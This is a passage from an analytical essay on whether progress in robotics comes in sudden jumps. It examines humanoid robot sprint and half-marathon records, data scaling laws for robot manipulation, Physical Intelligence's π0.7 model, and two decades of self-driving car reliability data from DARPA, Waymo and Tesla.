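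The half-marathon is a better test of endurance. Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025) reports 20 robot teams in the first race. More than 100 took part in the second, about 40% of them with robots that steered themselves (CGTN, 2026). A remote-controlled robot called Lightning, from the phone maker Honor, finished first in 48 minutes and 19 seconds. According to Xinhua Silk Road, the organisers multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2, which raised Lightning's to about 58 minutes, so the title went to another Honor robot, which steered itself and took 50:26. The robots ran the same route as the human competitors but in separate lanes, so they didn't have to avoid a crowd.

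### Stairs and doors

Humanoids still have trouble with stairs and doorways, which they don't meet on a flat running track. For its March 2026 article, Quanta Magazine asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics and Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, whether the two companies' flagship humanoids, Digit and Atlas, could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. "Not reliably," said Hurst. Kuindersma said he didn't think the problem was totally solved. At a conference three months earlier, speakers said that many humanoids still struggled to climb stairs (Fortune, 2025).

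Hurst has a commercial interest in making Digit sound capable, and Kuindersma has worked on Atlas for years, so their answers deserve weight. But they were answering a demanding question. The best robots of 2015 had already climbed the stairs in Pomona, and a good humanoid today can probably climb a particular staircase that its engineers have prepared it for, but it can't cope with every staircase it meets.

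Reliability is harder to achieve on stairs than on a track, because a misstep that would usually cause only a stumble on flat ground can cause a fall on stairs. Suppose a robot places its foot correctly on 99.9% of steps and climbs ten flights of 15 steps a day. It will miss a step about once a week, and could fall on someone below. Doors are hard for a different reason. A door swings along an arc and may push back, so a robot whose hand follows a slightly different path will strain against the hinges unless it can sense the force and yield to it.

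Obstacles slow robots down even at the games. 吳 reports in *天工機械人運動會亮眼* that Tiangong Omni won the 400 metres for smaller robots in 45.66 seconds but took 4 minutes 11.44 seconds over the 400-metre obstacle course, which included tyres, a seesaw and a platform to climb over. Global Times gives the same time for the winning team in the 4×100-metre relay, so one of the two reports is probably wrong. Whichever is right, a Tiangong robot or team took more than four minutes to cover 400 metres when it had to do something besides run.

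Some developers treat handling stairs and handling doors as separate skills. According to TechSpot, Flexion Robotics, a Swiss start-up, has its robots practise each skill in simulation and uses another AI system to choose between them. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't show how often the robots succeed on stairs they haven't seen.

Safety limits walking robots as well. Brooks argues in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that engineers still have problems to solve before people can safely be near a two-legged humanoid while it walks. Beijing News' *开赛两天连超人类纪录！解析天工Ultra如何竞速突围* (2026) reports that Guo Yijie, who led the development of Tiangong Ultra, thinks robots' movement has reached a high level but that making this performance highly reliable needs more work.

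### Measuring the sprint record

AI Impacts measures a jump in years, by dividing the latest gain by the past rate of progress. The 100 metres at the games had only one earlier winning result, so there is no past rate to use. If a 2024 race had been won in 22 seconds, the 2026 record would have come about 64 years early, but if the winning time had been 30 seconds, it would have come four years early.

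Other speed records can supply a rate, though none of them is a good match. According to Huanqiu, Wang Xingxing gave the H1's top speed as 3.3 metres per second in 2023 and 5 in August 2025, which is also roughly the average speed of its semi-final sprint. The table uses 5 metres per second as the level for 2025 and takes the earlier level from three different robots. The 2026 record, at an average of 11.6 metres per second, is then early by these amounts:

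| Earlier robot | Earlier speed | Years early, linear trend | Years early, exponential trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree H1, 2023 | 3.3 m/s | 7 | 3 |
| Cassie, 2022 | 4.0 m/s | 21 | 12 |
| ASIMO, 2011 | 2.5 m/s | 36 | 16 |

So the record is a moderate jump if the comparison starts from ASIMO or Cassie, and no jump if it starts from the H1. The unit also matters, because the linear figure for Cassie falls from 21 years to about seven when the record is measured in seconds instead of metres per second. The H1 comparison uses the H1's top speed but Tiangong Ultra's average. If Tiangong Ultra's top speed exceeded its average by as much as Usain Bolt's did, the linear figure would rise to about nine years, still just short of a jump. None of the jumps is robust, because every row rests on only two earlier points, and two of the rows use points from different kinds of machine.

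A change of slope fits better, because the gain came in several steps and from several robots. Honor's robots averaged about 7 metres per second over a half-marathon in April 2026, which is between the sprint speeds at the two games. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026) reports that Lightning also ran 100 metres in 8.94 seconds, and the first six robots in the 1,500 metres all beat the human record. When rival companies improve this much at the same time, it is probably because of something they can all buy or copy.

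The motors and training methods described above fit that description, and both were several years old by 2025. The latest gains seem to come from developing them further. World Journal's *百米跑8.64秒奪冠 北京天工Ultra機器人3度破人類紀錄* reports Guo's list of what changed in a year, none of it new in principle: stronger and faster joint motors, better cooling, a lighter and more streamlined body, and training for quick acceleration. A new race also gave companies a reason to build sprinters, which few had tried before, so part of the improvement was probably easy. An engineer on the smaller Tiangong Omni told Beijing News that it became fast enough to win only in the last month before the games.

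Progress in walking and running therefore seems to have come from two older advances that companies combined late and then developed very quickly. The next games should show whether the new rate of progress can last. If robots gained as much speed in the next year as they did in the last, they would run the 100 metres in about 5.5 seconds in 2027. A winning time of about 8 seconds would mean that progress had slowed to roughly the rate at which Unitree's H1 improved between 2023 and 2025.

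## Handling objects: what more data buys

The first robot games in Beijing disappointed the roboticist Benjie Holson, who thought people mostly want robots to do their chores. In September 2025 he published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a list of 15 household tasks he had filmed himself doing. The list has five events (doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet cleaning), each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. To win a medal, a robot had to do the task without human control in an uncut video, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson had.

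Holson chose tasks that he thought were just beyond the methods of the time. Engineers were teaching robots mainly by imitation, which meant recording a 10- to 30-second action hundreds of times. This works for folding towels, which takes little force and a precision of only one to three centimetres. Holson expected tasks with keys and peanut butter to be much harder, because a robot would need to feel how hard it was pushing. He says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that he thought the hardest tasks might take a year or a year and a half.

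Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of these tasks within three and a half months. According to its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the company trained its existing vision-language-action model further on each task, mostly with under nine hours of examples. Scientific American counts 11 tasks, probably because it includes peeling an orange, which the robot did with a metal tool that the rules didn't allow. The robots had no force sensors, but their wrist cameras could show, for example, how far the bread gave way under the knife.

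In these tests, the robots succeeded 52% of the time and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. That is good enough for a medal, because Holson's rules require only one good video. At that success rate, a robot has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. A household, though, would want it to succeed almost every time.

In January 2026 Holson wrote that robots had completed nearly all his tasks, about 15 months earlier than he had expected. Those 15 months are well short of the ten years needed to count as a jump, and they are relative to one expert's forecast, not a measured trend. No robot had yet hung up a dress shirt, which he had put three to ten years away, or peeled an orange without a tool. Physical Intelligence didn't attempt the shirt because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

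He then set 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, including hammering a nail flush with the wood, putting a cover on a duvet and catching an egg thrown from at least three feet away. Another is cleaning up spilled ketchup without leaving any residue, which he specified because some readers had complained that the robots in the first round only waved the sponge around. As of early September 2026, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the 15. About a week earlier, Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) had reported that humanoids broke sprint records but struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails.

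### Ten times the data

Suppose a company wants to turn a robot that succeeds half the time into one that almost never fails, and plans to do it by recording more demonstrations. Whether this is affordable depends on how quickly failures fall as the data grow. Studies of robot learning usually fit a scaling law of this form:

$$G(x) = B\,x^{-\alpha}$$

Here $x$ is the number of demonstrations, $G$ is the gap between the robot's score and a perfect score, and $B$ and $\alpha$ are fitted to the results. This is the same curve as Wright's law, with demonstrations in place of units produced. Halving the gap takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as much data, so progress requires a lot more data when $\alpha$ is small.

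Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, measured this curve on real robots. They used a collection of over a million demonstrations of 217 everyday tasks from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot. They trained a model on some or all of the collection, then trained it further on each of four test tasks: wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich. The robot attempted each task ten times in each of three settings, including one with unfamiliar objects and surroundings and one with visual distractions. Each action in a task earned 0, 0.5 or 1 point, and an overall score of 1 meant that every action was perfect.

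The average score was 0.28 without the AgiBot demonstrations, 0.47 with 100,000 of them, 0.53 with 250,000 and 0.58 with a million. Increasing the demonstrations tenfold, from 100,000 to a million, reduced the gap to a perfect score of 1 from 0.53 to 0.42, or by about a fifth. This gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.10. At that rate, halving the gap would take about 950 times as much data.

Shi and colleagues' own fit is more pessimistic, with an $\alpha$ of 0.08, which implies about 5,800 times as much data. They published $\alpha$ to only one significant digit, so the multiple for their curve could be anywhere from about 3,500 to 10,000. Part of the difference between the fits comes from the model trained on none of the AgiBot data. A power law can't include a point at zero, so they placed this model on the curve by counting its examples of the test tasks instead.

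A thousandfold increase would mean a billion demonstrations. If each lasted 30 seconds, 10,000 people recording for 2,000 hours a year would need about five months. A rich company could pay for that, but the robot would still score only about 0.79. All these figures extrapolate a trend measured over a tenfold range to a range a hundred times wider, so they are more useful as a warning about cost than as a forecast.

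### Variety and repetition

The million demonstrations were unusually varied, and the same number of less varied ones would have helped less. Shi and colleagues tested this by training on three different tenths of the data. Training on a random selection from every task gave a score of 0.46. Training on only the tenth of tasks most relevant to the tests gave 0.36, and training on only a tenth of the scenes (one scene might be a particular kitchen counter) gave 0.33.

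The random selection performed best even though 59% of its demonstrations included the skills that the tests required, compared with 71% for the selection of relevant tasks. Variety of scenes mattered most when the robot faced unfamiliar objects and surroundings. There, the random selection scored 0.13 higher than the selection from a few scenes, but only 0.08 higher than the selection of relevant tasks. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' earlier finding that performance followed a power law in the number of different environments and objects used in training.

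Some kinds of variety in training data are harmful. People who operate robots remotely do the same movement at different speeds, so the data pair nearly identical images with quite different commands. Shi and colleagues trained a small network to predict the usual speed for each situation, then rescaled the recordings to match. The score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, as much as they had gained by using two and a half times as many demonstrations.

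Varied data also takes more work to collect, because a company has to take its robots to many places instead of repeating one task in a laboratory. Holson told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence's results might not hold with a different table, different lighting and a different sock. He estimated that each step towards generalisation takes about ten times as much data.

### Tight tolerances

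Robots don't always need variety. In a factory, the same part may go into the same hole every day, and the difficulty is inserting it without jamming. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, studied how much data this takes, using a simulated robot arm that learned by imitation. They trained separate policies for different tolerances and numbers of demonstrations, then tested each in hundreds of attempts.

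For any fixed tolerance, the failure rate fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations. The exponent depended strongly on the tolerance:

| Task | Tolerance | Exponent $\alpha$ | Data needed to halve failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a peg in a hole | 10 mm clearance | 0.72 | 2.6 times |
| | 6 mm clearance | 0.49 | 4 times |
| | 4 mm clearance | 0.19 | 38 times |
| Stacking two slender blocks | base 20 mm wide | 0.26 | 14 times |
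| | base 8 mm wide | 0.06 | roughly 100,000 times |

The figures in the last column are calculated from the exponents. The largest figure is very uncertain because its exponent is so low that a small change in the exponent would change the figure several-fold.

Xu and colleagues also fitted a formula for the number of demonstrations $N$ needed to reach a chosen success rate at tolerance $P$:

$$\log N = \frac{m}{P - c} + n$$

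In this formula, $m$ and $n$ are fitted numbers and $c$ is the finest tolerance the system could reach with unlimited data. For the peg, $c$ was 2.35 mm. The term $1/(P-c)$ is nearly five times as large at 4 mm as at 10 mm, and would be nearly twelve times as large at 3 mm. Because the logarithm of $N$ depends on this term, the amount of data grows far faster than the term does.

Removing the robot's wrist camera raised this limit to 3.85 mm, while training on cleaner demonstrations lowered it to 1.27 mm. The original demonstrations came from a program that realigned the peg at the hole before pushing. It succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm, but its demonstrations were confusing to learn from. The cleaner ones came from a program that pushed the peg straight in. That program succeeded only about half the time, but the robot learned much better from its successes once the failures were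 discarded.

These results come from simulation, with only one training run for each combination of tolerance and amount of data, so the exact limits probably won't carry over to a real arm. But the pattern helps explain why a robot can fold towels well and still have trouble with a tight-fitting plug. If a company's robot is already near its limit, a better camera or clearer demonstrations will probably help it more than another year of recording.

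### The 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need video paired with the commands that moved the motors. The largest such collection at the time, recorded by people operating robots remotely, contained about one year of data and had taken slightly less than a year to gather. At that pace, Goldberg says, it would take 100,000 years to produce a robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT.

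But the pace won't stay the same. If the total doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years in about 17 years. Generalist AI, a robotics start-up, has since claimed to have trained a model on 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of data. If the figure is right and the recordings are comparable, the gap has already shrunk from a factor of 100,000 to about 3,000.

Robots may not need that much data either, since vision-language-action models have usually already learned from text and images. But Shi and colleagues' results suggest that even filling the whole gap might not be enough. A million 30-second demonstrations amount to about one year of data, so 100,000 years would be 100,000 times as much. Extending the trend in their results that far gives a score of about 0.83 to 0.87 out of 1.

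Goldberg considers two ways of getting data without recording robots at work, and thinks neither is ready. Simulation is still unreliable for handling objects, because tiny errors in friction or shape can determine whether a robot carries a glass or drops it. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people using their hands, but recovering exact finger movements from two-dimensional video is very hard.

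Goldberg proposes to put robots to work first. Engineers would combine learned policies with older methods that use separate modules for tasks such as planning movements or cleaning up sensor signals. People can test and repair each module. Robots built this way could do narrow jobs reliably enough to sell, and would record data while they worked. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has used this approach to sort over 100 million packages and collected 22 years of data in four years. Its machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and people step in to help.

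This plan's weakness is that paid work is repetitive. Twenty-two years of package-sorting data contain no examples of kitchen work, and Shi and colleagues found that robots learned much less from data covering a narrow range of tasks or scenes than from the same amount of varied data. Goldberg expects companies to get around this by moving gradually from one job to a similar one, as Ambi did from sorting packages to stacking them, but this would add variety slowly.

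*Science Robotics*, which published Goldberg's editorial, has also run a debate on whether data will solve robotics. Goldberg accepts that models trained mainly on data will eventually overtake hand engineering, so his disagreement with their supporters is about timing.

Physical Intelligence argues for collecting data on a large scale now. People can't put their physical skills into words or code, the company says, so robots have to learn them from examples. It argues that a varied enough collection would let robots learn each new task with little more data, without covering every task in advance. To test this, the company took a model already trained on other robot tasks and a model trained only on images and text, and gave both the same examples of Holson's tasks. The model with earlier robot training got 72% of the way through a task on average. The other got 9% of the way and never completed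 one.

This is good evidence that data from one task help with another. It doesn't show the extent of the benefit, since the better model still needed hours of new examples for most tasks and failed nearly half the time.

### Whether smooth laws rule out a jump

A smooth scaling law makes a jump less likely, but there are several ways one could still happen.

The first is a threshold effect. In a 20-step task where each step fails 10% of the time, the robot finishes 12% of its attempts. Suppose the company records ten times as much data. If failures fall as they did for the peg with 10 mm of clearance, the robot will finish 68% of its attempts. If they fall as they did with 4 mm of clearance, it will finish 26%. A robot could therefore go from useless to useful at simple chores that tolerate imprecision within one round of data collection, while improving slowly at chores that require precision.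 It would seem to have improved suddenly at some tasks and hardly at all at others.

A sudden increase in the supply of data could also cause a jump. If someone found a reliable way for robots to learn from YouTube videos, the supply would grow from one year of data to as much as 35,000 years. As with spending, the earlier trend determines how many years of progress this equals. If the largest collection had been doubling every year, the increase would equal 15 years of growth, but if it had been growing tenfold every year, it would equal less than five.

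Learning from video seems to be starting to work. A Physical Intelligence post from December 2025 describes skills beginning to transfer from videos of people to robots as developers scale up robot models. A large fleet of robots could also supply data quickly. If 100,000 robots each recorded eight hours a day, they would fill Goldberg's gap in about three years. That fleet would be more than twice the number of humanoids China built in the first half of 2026, and its work would have to be varied enough to be worth recording.

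However, even a large increase in data might not raise performance much. If Shi and colleagues' trend held, a hundred times as many demonstrations would raise the average score from 0.58 to somewhere between 0.71 and 0.74.

A change of method is harder to rule out, because each law describes only the method that produced it. Xu and colleagues tested a task in which a robot rolls a ball to a target. Their standard network's success rate stayed low and extra data brought no predictable gain, but when they used a larger network, failures fell along a clean power law. Extrapolating from the standard network's results would have led to the wrong conclusion that data didn't help.

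### Tasks outside the training data

Better generalisation would matter most, because it would reduce the data needed for each new task. In April 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a model called π0.7, and the company's post, *π0.7* (2026), claims a "step-change in generalization". Most of the evidence is in the technical paper, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026).

The main idea is to label each training example with how well it went. Bad demonstrations normally make a policy worse, because it learns movements somewhere between the good ones and the bad ones. Ai and colleagues labelled their recordings with the time taken, a quality rating from 1 to 5 and whether the robot had made a mistake. They could then train on failures as well as successes, and prompt the finished model for quality 5 and no mistakes. A second model can also supply pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds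 later.

Some of the results are measured comparisons. On tasks in its training data, such as making espresso and folding laundry, π0.7 performed about as well as models the company trained separately for each task. In four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in the training data, it followed instructions of three to six steps much better than the company's two earlier models. It also did much better than they did when Ai and colleagues told it to put the rubbish in the dish bin and the dishes in the rubbish bin, the reverse of its training data.

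The Decoder reports that the model folded T-shirts successfully 80% of the time on a heavy industrial robot with two arms. Physical Intelligence had no recordings of that robot folding anything, but the model had been trained on recordings of other robots folding laundry. According to the company, experienced operators did about as well when they first tried to fold shirts by controlling the same robot.

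The best-known demonstration is weaker evidence. A robot put a sweet potato into an air fryer while a person gave it step-by-step instructions. Live in the Future reports that the training data contained only two episodes with an air fryer, neither of which involved cooking. According to BusinessGhana, an early version of the experiment succeeded 5% of the time, and the rate rose to 95% after the researchers spent about half an hour improving the instructions. The model hadn't changed, so this sudden jump came from the better instructions.

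BusinessGhana also quotes Levine, of Physical Intelligence, as saying that nobody can yet tell the model to make toast and expect it to do the rest. A person has to walk it through the steps. Ai and colleagues can use recordings of this coaching to train another model to give the instructions. This avoids operating the robot remotely but still takes human effort for each new task.

Physical Intelligence ran these tests itself. Ai and colleagues also admit that their training data are so broad that they can't easily tell how new a test instruction is. For example, an instruction to wipe a spill in an unseen kitchen may closely resemble dozens in the training data.

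The tests also don't show whether π0.7 was a jump. It did better than its predecessors, but those came from the same company, and their record is too short to show how much progress ten years would normally bring.

Other companies have shown even less about generalisation. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), came out two months before π0.7. Of the six household tasks it examined, only laundry folding and tidying had worked in new homes with new objects. Physical Intelligence's robot turned its key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. The humanoid maker Figure released an uncut hour of a robot sorting parcels with a claimed accuracy of 95%. That is better evidence of reliability than a short clip, but the robot was about four times slower than an average worker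 and the video didn't show it handling other types of parcel.

In August 2026, Generalist said its latest model could complete a new task after a single human demonstration, according to Understanding AI. Skild AI soon made the same claim about its own model, for tasks up to ten minutes long. Physical Intelligence had used 176 examples for the sock task. If one demonstration were now enough for a task that hard, and the number needed had previously been halving every year, the drop from 176 to one would equal about seven and a half years of progress in less than one year.

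These are company claims, and the tasks may have been much easier than turning a sock inside out. Pete Florence, who runs Generalist, told Understanding AI that his company has basically solved coping with a new background, but that other kinds of generalisation are still difficult. His example was a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and is then given a backpack with buckles.

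## Self-driving cars: two decades of measured progress

Robots that handle household objects have only a few years of comparable results, too few to show whether they improve suddenly or gradually. Self-driving cars, which are robots with a single task, have a much longer record. Since 2004, race organisers, regulators and volunteers have recorded how far the cars get before something goes wrong.

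### Three races

In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose car could drive itself fastest across the Mojave Desert. No car got further than 7.3 miles. Five cars finished a similar course 19 months later, one of them after the ten-hour limit. DARPA held its third race in a mock town on a former air base, where the cars had to obey traffic rules while sharing the roads with human drivers and each other.

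| Race | Course | Cars that started | Cars that finished | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | 0 | 7.3 miles |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5 | 6 h 54 min |
| November 2007 | 60 miles in a mock town | 11 | 6 | 4 h 10 min |

The number of finishers excludes any car that stops short of the full distance, so a threshold effect could explain the change between 2004 and 2005. Suppose failures occur at random and every car in a race is equally reliable. In 2004, the best result among 15 cars was 7.3 miles, which suggests an average of only about two miles between failures. For five of 23 cars to finish 132 miles in 2005, the average would have to be about 87 miles. If it had risen only to 40 miles, about one car in 27 would have finished, so a twentyfold improvement could still have looked like failure.

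But the threshold doesn't explain everything, because the estimated average rose about fortyfold in 19 months. All but one of the 2005 starters also passed the 2004 record of 7.3 miles. Nobody can say how many years of progress this equals, because the 2004 race was the first of its kind and there was no earlier trend to compare it with. Cars had already gone much further on easier roads. In 1995 a car built by Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich drove itself for up to 158 kilometres at a stretch on the motorway, with a person ready to take over. The desert teams had started with hastily built machines, and much of their gain was probably the quick early improvement that Korzekwa noticed in other new technologies.

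### From the mock town to paid rides

In 2009 Google started the project that later became Waymo, with leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams that had won the 2005 and 2007 races. Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020, 13 years after six cars had finished the course in the mock town.

Many executives had expected faster progress. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none of those came true, even late.

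Several companies gave up. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors owned Cruise, which Brooks credits with the first regular service in the centre of a major city. In 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had just hit. General Motors suspended the service that year and disbanded it in December 2024.

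Waymo kept going and eventually grew quickly. It reported its first million miles without a driver in 2023 (Waymo, 2023), and had passed 127 million by September 2025 (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025) and reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026 (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026). Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025 (eWeek, *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*) and more than 500,000 in early 2026 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). The growth in distance has slowed, however. Waymo's cars drove about 47 million miles a quarter in the six months to March 2026 and about 51 million in the following quarter.

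According to El Español, the cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death.

Waymo calculated these figures itself, although it has to report crashes to federal authorities and an earlier analysis passed peer review. The comparison covers only surface streets, not freeways. Empty cars may also lower the injury rate, because they have no passengers to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Empty cars probably aren't the main reason for the low injury rate, since Waymo (2026) also found 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, and that doesn't depend on whether the car is carrying passengers.

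### Miles between failures

Crash rates measure how safe a service is once it runs without human drivers. The rate of human takeovers is a better measure of how quickly a car approached that point.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks progress by *time horizon*. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. In July 2025 METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared several fields. In software and reasoning, time horizons were doubling every two to six months. The time horizon of Tesla's driving system, which the company calls Full Self-Driving, was doubling about every 20 months.

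METR used a separate method for driving. In the other fields, it estimated how success falls as tasks take people longer. For Tesla it started from the average distance between disengagements, the moments when a driver takes over, and turned miles into hours by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. It gave city and highway miles equal weight. If failures come at a constant rate and the average time between them is $k$, the chance of driving for a time $t$ without one is

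$$P(t) = e^{-t/k}$$

This falls to one half when $t = k \ln 2$, or about $0.69k$. A car that averages ten hours between disengagements therefore has a time horizon of 6.9 hours.

That figure isn't really comparable to the two hours of programming an AI model can do, because a long program is usually harder to write than a short one, whereas a long drive mostly gives the car more chances to fail. A 50% success rate is also far too low for a car. By the same formula, the car in the example has a 99% chance of avoiding a disengagement for only about six minutes.

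The data come from the FSD Community Tracker, a website where Tesla owners record their drives. Fortune (2025) reports that volunteers log problems on the car's screen as they happen, and that the top contributors are recognized each week. The tracker defines a disengagement as critical if the driver stepped in for safety, such as to avoid an accident or stop the car from running a red light. To classify one, the driver has to judge what the car would have done next.

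Volunteers may also switch the system on only where they expect it to work well. The results also depend heavily on the mix of roads. In January 2025 the tracker's figure for city driving was 40 miles between critical interventions (Fortune, 2025), far below the figure for all roads. Tesla has better data but, Electrek notes, doesn't release them.

METR thinks a bigger problem is that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla and doesn't publish the data needed for a comparison. Waymo did report disengagements to California's regulator while it was testing with safety drivers. Its miles per disengagement rose from about 1,200 in 2015 to about 30,000 in 2020, doubling roughly every 13 months. But companies had some freedom to decide which disengagements to report, so this rate is uncertain as well.

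A newer analysis of the Tesla data suggests that progress has sped up. Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a post on a personal blog, gives these figures for the versions with the most data:

| Version of Tesla's system | Miles per critical disengagement |
|---|---|
| 10.12.2 (2022) | 128 |
| 11.4.4 (2023) | 208 |
| 12.6.4 (early 2025) | 209 |
| 13.2.9 (May 2025) | 395 |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 |
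| All of version 14, to June 2026 | 1,950 |

From 2022 to May 2025 the distance doubled about every 22 months, close to METR's estimate. In Roth's own fit, which gives the latest versions much more weight, the distance doubled every 0.97 years.

Version 14 might look like a jump. It reached 1,950 miles between critical disengagements about 16 years early if the earlier trend was linear, but only about three years early if it was exponential. Neither estimate is robust. The first release of version 14 appeared to reach 9,300 city miles, but that figure came from a small number of unusually clean drives and fell sharply as more people used the software. The 1,950 figure may still include some of that early luck, since the version with the most data recorded only 1,051 miles.

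A change of slope is more plausible. In version 12, Tesla began replacing hand-written driving rules with a neural network trained end to end. The table shows no immediate benefit, although 12.6.4 ran on cars with an older computer, which may have limited its performance. The large gains came one and two versions later. That would fit Korzekwa's pattern of quick early improvement, but six data points from volunteers can't establish it.

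A hundredfold gain requires 6.6 doublings, which take about 11 years at one doubling every 20 months and between six and seven years at Roth's rate. Waymo removed its safety drivers at a reliability that Roth puts at about 48,000 miles between disengagements on mixed roads. He expects Tesla to reach that level around 2031, with a range of 2030 to 2033. That range is too narrow, because by 2032 his forecast of the distance between disengagements spans a factor of about a hundred, which is more than six years of progress at his own rate.

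### Why the last failures take so long

Suppose a car can't handle a certain kind of junction, which it meets once every 100 miles. It has a second problem every 200 miles, a third every 400, and so on. Each time engineers fix the most common remaining problem, the total failure rate halves. But if they need ten examples of a problem to fix it, they need 1,000 miles of driving for the first, 2,000 for the second and about a million for the eleventh. To keep halving the failure rate at a steady pace, they have to increase the driving exponentially. They can reduce the driving needed by simulating rare situations, but only those they think of.

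Waymo's trouble with roadworks shows that a rare problem can persist after attempts to fix it. The company began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It stopped in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June to correct the software and returned to the freeways in July. That November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. California then barred Waymo from all the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that these incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo also paused freeway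 rides elsewhere, and that it had been offering freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas.

CBS News lists other situations that the cars handled badly, including flooded streets and stopped school buses. These failures are compatible with the low injury rate. Waymo says nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents that led to the ban, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the company's crash rate per million miles is falling. But accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year because more of the cars were on the road. In a large enough fleet, a situation that one car would meet once in a century comes up every week.

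Rare failures are also slow to measure. At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have an 11% chance of having at most one injury crash in its first million miles. After 271 million miles, the self-driving cars had about 182 injury crashes, compared with 1,023 expected at the human rate, a difference too large to be luck.

Deaths are much rarer, at about one per 80 million miles on American roads. If a fleet covers $n$ miles without a death, its true death rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ per mile, at 95% confidence. It would need about 240 million miles without a death just to show that it is no worse than average. Waymo now drives that far in a little over a year, but a company with a hundred cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would need 48 years. Every important software change also makes the earlier miles weaker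 evidence about the cars now on the road.

Tesla is still near the start of this process. Its system for private cars requires active supervision. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial rides in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, and the federal regulator opened an audit of the car's certification the same day, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Brooks had written in January that realistic deployment of such a car was years away, so this small service came sooner than he expected. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* cites Tesla's claim of 3.11 million driverless miles without an injury from January to mid-October. This isn't comparable with Waymo's record, because Tesla's driverless cars mostly keep to limited areas at low speed. The median speed before the crash was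 one mile per hour in the 43 crash reports for Tesla's taxi service, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*.

### What "self-driving" came to mean

Brooks points out that the goal has changed. A self-driving car used to mean one that a family could own and send anywhere, with nobody driving it, on board or remotely. Today the phrase usually means a taxi service that operates in certain cities and has people help when a car gets stuck.

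When a car needs help, it sends these people its camera images, and they answer a question or tell it where on the road to go. They don't normally steer. Brooks describes an empty Waymo on his street in San Francisco that tried three times to squeeze past a lorry unloading a pallet. He blocked it on foot each time. After a pause it turned round and drove away, and he infers that a remote helper had told it what to do. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

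The companies don't publish how often their cars need human help, but Brooks reports that it is believed to be every few miles. He thinks this rate will decide whether the business makes money. He also has a stake in whether cars that need such help count as driverless, because he predicted in 2018 that a taxi service of this kind wouldn't exist before 2032. Passengers riding with nobody in the driver's seat may not care much whether the car sometimes needs help.

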